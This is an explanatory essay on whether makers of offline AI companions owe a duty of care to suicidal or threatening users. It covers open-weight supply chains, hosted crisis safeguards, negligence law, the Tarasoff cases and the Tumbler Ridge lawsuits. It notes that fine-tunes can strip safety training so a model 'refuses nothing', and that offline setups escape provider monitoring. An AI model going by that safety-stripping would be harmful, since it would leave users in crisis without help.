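# Duty of care when a locally run AI companion meets a user in crisis

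## What a locally run companion is, and what it cannot do in a crisis

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Most companions run on a company's servers, which receive the user's messages and send back replies. A locally run companion generates its replies on the user's own computer or phone and sends nothing to a provider. It depends on an open-weight model, which is a language model whose weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output) anyone can download, run and alter, usually under a licence.

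In a crisis, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, a plan or an intention to act, a company that hosts the companion can at least detect the message and respond to it, but nobody can do so if the conversation never leaves a laptop. After the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT, the newsletter Hyperdimensional asked what would happen when the same facts recurred with a local model that no developer could monitor. The answer depends partly on the technology and partly on who, among the people who made the companion's parts, owes its user a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone or, in special cases, to protect them.

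Anyone having suicidal thoughts can reach a trained person now by calling or texting 988 in the United States. People elsewhere can use the Find a Helpline directory or call their local emergency number.

### From release to bedroom

The base developer is the organisation that trains and releases the original model. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. The base developer picks the training data, decides how the model should answer a suicidal user, tests whether it does, and writes the licence. Nearly all of its influence ends on release day. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, repeats the common remark that open models have no "undo button". The developer can publish a better version later or ask websites to take the old one down, but it cannot change or delete a copy already on someone's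 disk.

The fine-tuner comes next, training the released model further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps romantic dialogue or horror fiction. This changes the model's weights and can remove the base developer's safety training to the point that the model refuses nothing. Fine-tuners are often hobbyists, and several may contribute to one model. Lee and colleagues describe a forum member who posted a fine-tune called WizardVicunaLM but lacked the computing power to make it in other sizes. Other members donated computing power, then trained and shared versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. A fine-tuner can correct a mistake in the next upload but, like the base developer, cannot change copies that people already have.

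Somebody then has to shrink the model to fit home hardware. Parameters usually come as 16-bit numbers, two bytes each, so a model with 8 billion of them takes up 16 gigabytes. Rounding each number to 4 bits brings that down to about 4 gigabytes. That fits on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, the minimum that the makers of SillyTavern, a free chat program, recommend for running a model at home. Engineers call this rounding quantisation, and hobbyists commonly save the result in a file format called GGUF. Lee and colleagues found that forum members often posted such files without a standard test comparing them with the originals. If nobody has checked a compressed model's general quality, probably nobody has checked its replies to a suicidal user.

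A distributor, typically a model hub such as Hugging Face, makes the model file available to the public. The hub decides which files to host and what warnings to display with them. It can delete a listing at any time, which stops new downloads from that site but doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Some r/LocalLLaMA members predicted that deletions would only push people towards less trustworthy sources such as torrents.

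On the user's machine, one program runs the model and another usually provides the chat window. KoboldCpp, which a volunteer split off from an older project, is an example of the first. SillyTavern, which over 300 people have contributed to, is an example of the second. Its users write or download a "character card", a set of prompts that tells the model which character to play. The makers of the program, the character and the settings all count as app builders. They decide whether a helpline number appears on the screen and whether a second program checks the messages. They also keep a little more influence than anyone else upstream, because people update software more readily than they replace a model they like. SillyTavern's stable version typically changes once a month, but the user has to go online and install the update.

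Once the download finishes, the user has full control of the companion and can swap the model, rewrite the character and delete any warning in it. Everyone else can change only what they publish later.

### What hosted providers do when a user appears suicidal

Hosted services begin with automatic detection. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* explains that the company runs a classifier, a small model that scans active conversations, on its Claude.ai app. If the classifier flags a suicidal remark, or fiction centred on suicide, a banner with sources of help appears. Under Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm risk, the helplines depend on the user's location. The user may also see an offer to write a digital safety plan, which Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes as a short personal plan for getting through a crisis.

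Companion companies have similar safeguards. The companion app CHAI scans every message in real time and, when it finds self-harm content, withholds the reply or substitutes a safer one, according to its *Urgent Help and Support Services*. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* for its chatbot Pi also combines detection with referral to local services, and the California Legislature's *CA SB243* now requires companion-chatbot operators to have a protocol of this kind. Replika tells users in immediate danger to leave the app and call the emergency services. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described another server-side measure, a router that passed conversations with acutely distressed users to a model that reasons before it answers.

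Escalation means telling a person who can act that the user is at risk. For adults, the most developed version is probably the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of suicide that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small trained team reviews the conversation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with no transcript. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that the feature works only on personal accounts and is not an emergency service. It helps only users who set it up beforehand, and *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports trouble finding it.

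For teenagers, the alert goes to a parent. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes alerts that require linked accounts, which the parent or the teenager can unlink at any time. Trained reviewers look at a self-harm concern before any notice goes out. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced a similar scheme for the Meta AI chatbot. Staff review every flagged chat and alert the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

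Providers are more divided about calling the authorities. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when any user of Meta AI, adult or teenager, appears to be at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made over 19,000 referrals worldwide in 2025. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies police of imminent and credible threats to other people, but for suicidal users it lists only crisis resources and contacts. OpenAI's earlier *Helping people when they need it most* gave privacy as the reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that it was working on a way to reach emergency services when it could not reach a teenager's parent, but OpenAI's current parental-controls page doesn't mention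 this.

Most of these measures depend on something that an offline companion lacks.

| Measure | Needs a connection | Needs an account | Needs a human | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply urges the user to seek help | No | No | No | Survives, unless later training removed it |
| A separate classifier scans the messages | Yes, as providers run it | No | No | Lost, unless the app builder packs one with the program |
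| A banner shows helplines for the user's region | Yes | No | No | Lost, though the program could store a list of numbers |
| A router switches to another model | Yes | No | No | Lost |
| Staff review the conversation | Yes | Usually | Yes | Lost |
| A parent or chosen contact gets an alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lost |
| The provider calls police or emergency services | Yes | Yes, or another way to find the user | Yes | Lost |

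Hosting a chatbot remotely does not guarantee that it will refer a user in crisis to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on tests in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. A companion that runs offline can still display a phone number for the user to call.

### Three setups that people call "local"

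In a fully offline setup, the model and the chat program both run on the device, and no data leaves it. This setup loses everything marked "lost" in the table. ChinaTalk's *Chinese Labs' Latest Product?* describes one that its writer built in about four hours, running a model with 8 billion parameters on a MacBook Air with the Wi-Fi switched off for the conversation.

A chat program that runs locally may still call a remote model, and the window may look identical either way. SillyTavern, for example, is only an interface, which can connect to a model on the same machine or to a company's servers. If it connects to a company's servers, the company receives every message and could scan it. But someone who reaches Anthropic's or OpenAI's models this way probably gets the model's trained reply without the banner or the alert, because Anthropic's protocol places its detection in the consumer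 app and OpenAI ties Trusted Contact to a ChatGPT account.

A local model can also have internet access. SillyTavern has a web-search extension, so a model running at home could look up a crisis service in the user's town. An app developer could also have the program text a friend the user named in advance. No provider reviews the conversation in this setup either, and escalation happens only if someone has written the code for it and the user has left it switched on.

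### How many people use them, and why

There appears to be no published count of people who use companions offline, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one, because the software sends no usage data. The available figures measure related things. ChinaTalk cites a founding developer of SillyTavern who knew of at least two Chinese communities built around the program, each with more than 100,000 members. But the Chinese role-players ChinaTalk interviewed overwhelmingly preferred American frontier models, which are mostly closed and remote, so many of those members may never run a model at home. ChinaTalk also reports that role-play accounted for more text than any other use of open models in a 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter is a gateway to hosted models, so none of that traffic was offline. Lee and colleagues counted 61,408 people who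 commented on r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025, but those people were discussing all uses of local models, including coding. Together the figures make it likely that offline companions have more than a handful of users, but they don't support an estimate.

The reasons people run models locally are better documented. Members of r/LocalLLaMA wanted to keep personal data away from companies, and one ran models locally in therapy work to protect patients' privacy. They disliked hosted models that changed without notice. Many resented safety filters and sought out "uncensored" fine-tunes for horror stories and erotic role-play. One compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Permanence must also matter a lot to someone attached to a particular character, because no company can retire or change a model stored on the user's own disk.

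Research on hosted services suggests why people in distress might share these motives. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found that people valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and non-judgmental. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) found that users told their companions a great deal while trying to keep personal information from the companies behind them. Neither study covers local models. Still, a person who wants to confide in a companion without sharing personal information with a company has an obvious reason to run one locally, but that privacy also rules out a human reviewer.

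### The four elements of negligence

Negligence law largely determines whether anyone in the supply chain is liable for a death. It requires people who carelessly injure others to compensate them. The claimant, usually the family in a suicide case, has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The outline below applies in most common-law countries, with many local differences.

Duty means that the defendant owed the injured person reasonable care. People generally owe it for what they do, as a driver does to other road users and a manufacturer does to those who use its goods. They seldom owe it for failing to help. In most common-law places, someone who walks past a drowning person has broken no rule unless the two have a special relationship, such as therapist and patient, that legally requires protective action. A lot therefore depends on how the family frames its complaint. It is much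 harder to win by arguing that the defendant never called for help, which is an omission, than by arguing that the defendant released a model that encouraged the user, which is an act.

Breach means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place. The American judge Learned Hand wrote the test as an inequality in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if

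B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely put numbers in, but the formula helps to sort precautions. With a death as the loss, L is very large, and a stored helpline number costs next to nothing. Monitoring every user's private conversations carries a very large B. Strictly, P should be only the part of the risk that the precaution would remove, and for a line of text that may be much smaller than the risk itself.

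To prove causation, the family must show that the death would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is difficult when a base model, a fine-tune, a compressed file and a character description all shaped the same reply. The family must also show that the carelessness and the death are connected closely enough to hold the defendant liable. Courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause, which is a later event, such as a voluntary act, that breaks the legal link between a careless act and the harm.

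Damage means a loss that the law compensates. Death and physical injury qualify, and statutes commonly allow close relatives to sue over a death. Distress alone often doesn't qualify, or qualifies only under narrow conditions. If a companion gives a very bad reply but the user then phones a friend and comes to no harm, there is probably no negligence claim, however careless the companion's makers were.

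### The case of Martin

Martin, an invented example, is 41, lives alone and owns a gaming computer. He wants to keep his conversations private, so he installs a free companion program that a few volunteers maintain. He downloads a role-play model from a public hub, choosing a 4-bit file that fits his graphics card. Its author, known only by a username, fine-tuned a large company's open-weight model on romantic and dramatic dialogue so that it would stay in character and refuse less. The company had trained the original model to urge suicidal users to seek help, but nobody has tested whether the fine-tuned version still does.

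Martin picks a character that comes with the program, disconnects the computer from the internet, and talks to the character most evenings for five months. One night he types that he intends to die, has a plan, and has chosen the day. He threatens nobody else. He has no therapist, but he has a sister who would come if he rang, and his phone is on the desk. The program saves the conversation to a folder on his disk. The company, the fine-tuner, the volunteers and the hub have no copy of it and don't know he exists.

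## When a therapist must break confidence to protect someone else

If Martin had said the same things to a therapist, the therapist would have known about the danger and might have had a legal duty to act. American judges developed this duty mainly in cases where a patient threatened someone else. A client's own suicide raises separate issues, but the fullest account of when one person is liable for another's violence comes from the cases about threats to others.

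### Confidentiality and privilege

A therapist's duty of confidentiality forbids revealing what a client says unless the client permits it or there is a legal reason. Privilege is a narrower rule of evidence that stops a court from forcing the therapist to reveal it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) established the privilege in federal courts. Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed Ricky Allen on duty and afterwards had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. The administrator of Allen's estate sued and asked for Beyer's notes, which Redmond and Beyer refused to hand over even when the trial judge ordered it. The judge told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond, and they awarded $545,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed.

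Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that a doctor can often treat a physical illness from an examination and tests, but a therapist depends on what the patient is willing to say. Patients who expect disclosure will say less. Stevens also thought the privilege would deprive courts of little evidence, because without it patients would seldom make damaging admissions. The appeals court had wanted judges to weigh the need for evidence against the patient's privacy in each case. The Supreme Court rejected this approach because patients must be able to predict whether a conversation is protected.

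Justice Scalia pointed out in dissent that people have mostly taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, none of whom has a privilege, and that the new rule would sometimes stop people from proving valid claims. A companion is probably closer in law to a bartender than to Beyer, because the privilege covers licensed professionals. What Martin types to his character is therefore unlikely to be privileged, however confidential it feels to him.

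In a footnote quoted in *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, the majority wrote that the privilege must sometimes "give way", for example when only the therapist's disclosure can avert a serious threat of harm. That footnote led to a long dispute over a "dangerous patient exception", according to the column *Privilege in the Federal Courts* (2008). Several federal appeals courts have since decided that a therapist who warned a possible victim, as therapists may have to do, still can't be made to testify against the patient at a later criminal trial.

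### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

A therapist's duty to break confidence to protect someone else comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, decided with two colleagues that Poddar should be committed for observation, and asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered the copies and the therapy notes destroyed, and told staff not to pursue commitment.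 Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. In 1974 the court ruled that the therapists had a duty to warn her. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced that duty with a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning her, telling someone likely to warn her, notifying the police or taking some other reasonable step. The court decided only that the parents could bring such a claim, not whether the therapists had been careless.

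Justice Tobriner, writing for the majority, accepted that a duty to act traditionally requires a special relationship, but held that the relationship could be with either the dangerous person or the victim. The therapists' relationship with Poddar was therefore enough, even though they had none with Tarasoff. He compared the therapists to doctors, whom courts had already held liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

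The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists who predict violence are wrong more often than they are right. Tobriner replied that therapists need only use the ordinary skill of their profession, and that Moore and his colleagues had in fact predicted the killing. He added that an unnecessary warning does far less damage than a death. The state legislature had already made an exception to the privilege for dangerous patients, and Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." He told therapists to disclose only what was needed to avert the danger, and to do so discreetly.

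The court found that the police, by contrast, had no duty to warn Tarasoff. The officers had heard about the danger and had even had Poddar in custody, but that did not create a duty because they had no special relationship with him or with her.

Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had foreseen the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for violence they should have foreseen but did not, because he doubted that the profession had a reliable standard for foreseeing it. Justice Clark dissented altogether and expected the new duty to increase violence overall. He feared that people who needed treatment would avoid it, that patients would hold back their violent thoughts, and that treatment would fail without trust. He also thought that therapists worried about lawsuits would confine more patients who were harmless.

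### How later law drew the limits

The same court narrowed the duty four years later in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender into his mother's custody, although he had said that if released he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy who lived a few doors away. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened a particular child. The judges thought a general warning to local parents would have done little good. The result is harsh, because the neighbourhood was small and the threat was specific except for the child's name.

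In 1985 California's legislature wrote the duty into section 43.92 of its Civil Code. A therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. This largely adopted Mosk's position, since a therapist who hears no threat can't be sued for failing to predict violence. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) explains that a 2013 amendment changed the duty "to warn and protect" into a duty only to protect. Therapists can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

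It was less clear who had to communicate the threat. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a patient told his father that he was thinking of harming his former girlfriend's new partner, and the father told the therapist. The patient killed the man soon afterwards. A California appeals court held that a threat passed on by a close relative could count as the patient's communication if the relative was trying to help with the treatment. GoodTherapy's *Tarasoff v. Regents* describes this as extending the original ruling to threats reported by family members. The duty still applies only if someone tells the therapist about the threat.

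Washington State went further in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). A psychiatrist had treated a man on and off for years and knew that he had sometimes had suicidal and homicidal thoughts. The man killed a former girlfriend and one of her sons, but he had not named either of them to the psychiatrist as a target. The state's supreme court held that a clinician must take reasonable precautions to protect anyone the patient might foreseeably endanger, whether or not the victim is identifiable. Clinicians in Washington can therefore have a duty to protect others because of a patient's dangerous tendencies, even if the patient has made no specific threat.

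By Lior's count, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit it without requiring it, and four recognise no such duty in any form. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt the California duty because a state statute already allowed therapists to disclose threats to the police or medical staff but did not require them to. A Texan therapist who stays silent about a threat may therefore avoid liability that a Californian therapist would face.

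### Four conditions for a duty to protect

For all their differences, the cases that impose a duty on therapists have four things in common.

The duty in *Tarasoff* depended on the therapists' special relationship with the dangerous patient. The police had no such relationship, so they had no duty to warn. The court left open whether foreseeable harm alone might ever be enough, but has since largely ruled that out. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), it held that a claimant who says a defendant should have protected them from a third party must first show a special relationship or another recognised source of duty. If the claimant does, judges then consider policy factors that may limit the duty, such as the burden on the defendant and the availability of insurance. The defendant needn't be a licensed professional. In a 2018 case about a stabbing at the University of California, Los Angeles,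 the court found a special relationship between a university and its students, because students depend on the university for a safe classroom and the university has considerable control over it.

The defendant also knew of the threat, or had information that would have led a competent professional to recognise it. California's statute now requires a communicated threat, while Washington law requires less.

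There was a foreseeable victim. California requires someone reasonably identifiable, and Washington requires only someone within the range of danger.

Finally, the defendant had the power to act. Courts rarely list this as a separate element, because a therapist can nearly always telephone somebody. But it follows from the standard of reasonable care, which can't require the impossible, and it helps explain *Thompson*, where the judges doubted that a warning would have worked. A program on a disconnected computer may have no way to contact anyone.

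### Do these laws prevent violence?

Clark's prediction can be tested, since states adopted their laws in different years and some never made them mandatory. The economist Griffin Edwards did this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), with a model of roughly this form:

log(homicide rate) = β × (mandatory law in force) + state effect + year effect + other factors

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect removes national rises and falls. The coefficient β is the change in a state's homicide rate associated with the law, compared with states that had no such law at the time. Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5 per cent. In a state with 8 homicides a year per 100,000 people, that would mean 0.4 more per 100,000. He suggested that this may happen because patients conceal violent thoughts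 or avoid treatment, and because therapists avoid patients who seem dangerous.

The direction of the result is plausible, but the size is hard to believe. A duty on therapists can affect only homicides committed by people who are in therapy or would have been without the duty. If these people commit 5 per cent of all homicides, a 5 per cent rise in the total means the law doubled the number they commit. If they commit 10 per cent, it means the law raised that number by half. Edwards used statewide totals, which don't show whether any killer had avoided therapy or kept quiet with a therapist.

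The timing of these laws is another difficulty. Many legislatures passed them in the second half of the 1980s, when the crack trade was raising homicides much more in some states than in others. A year effect can't remove a shock that varies between states. Econometricians have also shown since 2014 that models of this kind can mislead when places adopt a policy at different times and its effect changes over time. The study is some evidence that a duty to warn can backfire, but the 5 per cent figure is not very reliable.

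Givelber, Bowers and Blitch surveyed therapists for *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (1984) and found that they commonly misread the ruling as a requirement to warn the victim, when it required reasonable care. Therapists who make this mistake may give a warning when closer treatment would protect the victim better.

Clark's worry applies to chatbots too. Patients who feared disclosure had to either hold back in therapy or avoid it. A chatbot user who fears that a company will call the police can switch to a model that runs at home and keep talking. Nobody seems to have measured how many do, but privacy is already one of the main reasons people give for running models locally. If hosted services had a strict duty to report, some of the users it was meant to identify would probably switch to local models.

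### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A federal court in California is now considering whether any such duty binds an AI company. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two of them relatives at home and six at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. According to a complaint quoted by Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

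The plaintiffs say that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's government makes a similar allegation in its own suit (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Thirty complaints filed in September also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the reviewers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role in such decisions. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting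 them.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relied on the therapist cases in a filing of 29 October. He argued that ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter, and that OpenAI therefore had a similar duty to protect the people they threatened. OpenAI's lawyers replied in a motion to dismiss all 41 suits that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT are "licensed psychotherapist[s]" under California law. In the same motion, they denied any duty to warn the police and claimed the same free speech protection that books and video games have under the First Amendment.

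OpenAI's point about the licence is a good answer to a claim under section 43.92, which applies only to psychotherapists. It is weaker against a common law claim, because the UCLA case shows that judges will find a special relationship without a licence if there is enough dependence and control. The legislature also wrote section 43.92 to limit therapists' liability, so a company outside the section isn't protected by those limits. Stacey still has to persuade the judge that talking to a general-purpose chatbot resembles treatment. A therapist accepts each patient individually, assesses them and owes them professional care, while OpenAI does none of this and offers an account to almost anyone.

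The free-speech argument doesn't fit the failure-to-warn claim very well. It could help OpenAI against the allegation that ChatGPT's replies encouraged the shooter, but the alleged failure to call the Canadian police was a decision by OpenAI's staff rather than something ChatGPT wrote.

In another suit against OpenAI, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge case, where staff had read the conversations. A California case also has an identifiable victim, which makes it the closest of the three to *Tarasoff* on that point. The plaintiff, who uses the name Doe, says in the *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that OpenAI offered to suspend the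 account of the user she fears and take some steps to stop him opening new ones. She says it did not commit to helping her protect herself, notifying other victims or working with the police.

Lior thinks courts should recognise a narrow duty for companies whose systems have flagged a user and whose staff have reviewed the conversation. Companies owe their users weaker confidentiality than therapists owe their patients, so a warning would be a smaller breach of confidence. The main difficulty is scale. If 10 in every million users went on to attack someone, and a classifier caught 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everybody else, it would flag about 10,000 people per million, of whom only nine or ten would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but false alarms would also far outnumber correct flags for any other rare event. Human review would remove many of the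 false alarms, which is a good reason to limit the duty to reviewed cases.

The court may never decide the point. OpenAI argued in September that the suits belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia law. *Tarasoff* does not bind courts in British Columbia, so Stacey's argument would lose its main authority if the suits moved there.

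On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December with narrow redactions. She found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to keep them secret (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Conversations about weapons and explosives stay sealed for now. As of 5 December there was no reported ruling on the motion to dismiss, and the plaintiffs' account of what the reviewers recommended remains an allegation.

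### Martin's companion under the four conditions

Martin has threatened nobody else, so even a therapist would have no duty to protect a third party from him. To test the conditions, suppose he had typed a threat to kill a neighbour and given the neighbour's name.

| Condition | Poddar's therapists | OpenAI before Tumbler Ridge | Makers of Martin's companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relationship | Yes, with the patient | Disputed | Very doubtful |
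| Knowledge of the threat | Yes | Staff read the flagged account; its seriousness is disputed | None |
| Foreseeable victim | Yes, easily identified | Disputed | Yes, on the changed facts |
| Power to act | Yes | Yes, by contacting police | None |

Knowledge is the condition most clearly missing. The model processed the threat only on Martin's own computer. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but it is hard to see how that rule could cover a copy of a program that sends no reports to anyone and that Martin can rewrite or delete. *Tarasoff*'s phrase about what a therapist "should have determined" doesn't make up for this lack of knowledge, because it concerns a professional who has the patient in the room and misreads what he says. The company that trained the base model surely knows that a few of its many users will be violent or suicidal. But the county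 in *Thompson* knew much more than that about one particular boy, and it still owed no warning.

The volunteers who maintain the program are also unable to act. They have no way to find Martin or his neighbour, and neither their next update nor a deletion from the hub would stop him in time.

The relationship is more arguable. Martin has talked to the character most evenings for five months and may well depend on it. The volunteers wrote the character and presumably hoped people would grow fond of it, but they have never dealt with Martin and have no control over how he uses it. In the UCLA case, the students depended on the university, which also controlled the classroom.

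Only the condition about the victim can be met without a connection, since it depends on what the user writes. If Martin used the same chat window to reach a hosted model, the company running it would receive the threat and might trace him through his account or payment details. The argument would then be much the same as the one over Tumbler Ridge.

### Can a maker profit from chosen ignorance?

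Lior warns that an overbroad duty could push companies that host AI services to stop monitoring users, because a company may be liable only for dangers it knows about. Lior expects that courts would reject such wilful blindness, given the clear evidence that serious harm already occurs.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out a test for wilful blindness in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A company would come close to meeting this test if it ran a classifier, saw how many violent users it found and then switched it off to escape liability. It would still hold the messages on its servers but no longer check them. Even then, it would know only that some user was probably dangerous, not which one.

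The volunteers behind Martin's program don't fit the test well. They never had his messages, so they couldn't have ignored them. They also had reasons unrelated to lawsuits for building an offline program, since many of its users want privacy and a small group with no income can't pay for servers. It helps to ask whether a maker would have chosen the same design if no one could sue, and the volunteers almost certainly would have.

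The result of the check might be different for a business that sold a hosted companion as emotional support, was sued over a user's violence, and then moved the same product onto customers' phones while its lawyers discussed the advantages in emails. The objection is strong here because the business would have kept its customers and revenue and given up only its ability to notice danger. If it kept accounts and subscriptions, a court might also find that it has a relationship with its customers that the volunteers lack with their users.

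A duty to warn is an awkward remedy even against this business. If a court treated the maker of an offline companion as knowing everything its users typed, the maker could comply only by sending their conversations off their devices, which would end private companions. The same reasoning would apply to encrypted messaging services, and even to word processors in which people keep diaries. Judges would probably not go that far without a statute.

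The objection works better as an argument about what the maker did before release. By then the base developer, the fine-tuner and the app builder all knew, or could easily have found out, that some users would be in crisis and that nobody would be watching. A design claim, that they built the companion carelessly, doesn't depend on their knowing about Martin. Under Learned Hand's test, running the companion offline justifies spending more on testing its replies before release, because a bad reply is more likely to lead to harm when no reviewer can step in.

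## When a professional must try to prevent a client's suicide

Martin has threatened only himself, as most companion users in crisis probably do. American courts treat this differently from a threat to someone else. In *Tarasoff*, the therapists could have warned a woman who had no other way of learning about the danger. Martin already knows he is in danger, and a therapist who told his sister would override the wishes of the person at risk. The usual rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger also applies to suicide, but judges have made exceptions for hospitals, jails, therapists and some schools.

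### Poor treatment and failure to warn

In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal separated a psychiatrist's duty to treat a suicidal patient competently from any duty to tell her family. Daniel Greenson, a Berkeley psychiatrist, was treating Tammy Bellah as an outpatient and had written in his notes that she was disposed to suicide. She died in April 1973, while her parents were spending the academic year in New Jersey. They argued that Greenson should have taken steps to prevent her death and warned them how serious her condition was.

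The court accepted that the first argument could support a claim. A psychiatrist who knows that a patient is likely to attempt suicide owes her care that meets the profession's standard, and a trial with expert witnesses would have to settle whether Greenson had met it. But the court held that he had no duty to warn the parents. The judges read *Tarasoff* as permitting disclosure only to avert danger to others, and thought that making psychiatrists report suicidal outpatients could inhibit treatment. The parents still lost because they had sued too late.

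*Bellah* decided only what a psychiatrist must do. Twenty years later, in *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998), the California Court of Appeal reversed a ruling that a psychiatrist owed a patient no duty because the patient was an outpatient. The California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT) tells its members that courts generally expect "reasonable" steps to prevent a client's suicide, but that no list of steps suits every client. American health-privacy rules allow a clinician to warn a relative if the danger to the patient is serious and imminent.

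Lior suggests extending AI companies' duty to cover users' self-harm, perhaps by requiring the companies to warn the authorities or a designated relative. Lior cites *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father says that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. A company with that much information may well owe the user something. But requiring a chatbot company to call an adult user's family would impose a greater duty on it than *Bellah* imposes on a psychiatrist. Lior also proposes an emergency contact chosen by the user in advance, which avoids most of that difficulty.

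### Counsellors without a licence

Kenneth Nally, 24, belonged to a Protestant church in Los Angeles County with more than 10,000 members. In March 1979 he survived a suicide attempt, and in hospital he told two pastors that he was sorry he had survived. The pastors told nobody because they assumed the staff knew his state of mind. After his discharge, one of the pastors took him in, urged him to keep his appointments with a psychiatrist and sent him to a doctor, who recommended a psychiatric hospital. Nally refused to go, and his parents turned down the psychiatrist's offer to arrange an involuntary admission. He died by suicide about two weeks after leaving hospital.

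After Nally's suicide, his parents sued Grace Community Church and four of its pastors. An appeals court held that all "nontherapist counselors", religious or secular, must refer suicidal people to professionals. The Supreme Court of California rejected that duty in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Earlier decisions had required hospitals to protect suicidal patients on their own wards, but the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. The court held that knowing of the danger did not by itself create a duty. It also found little connection between the pastors' conduct and the death, since Nally had seen five physicians and a psychiatrist in his last weeks. The judges feared that a duty to refer would stifle free and religious counselling, and that the people who most needed help would stay away for fear of being committed because of what they disclosed.

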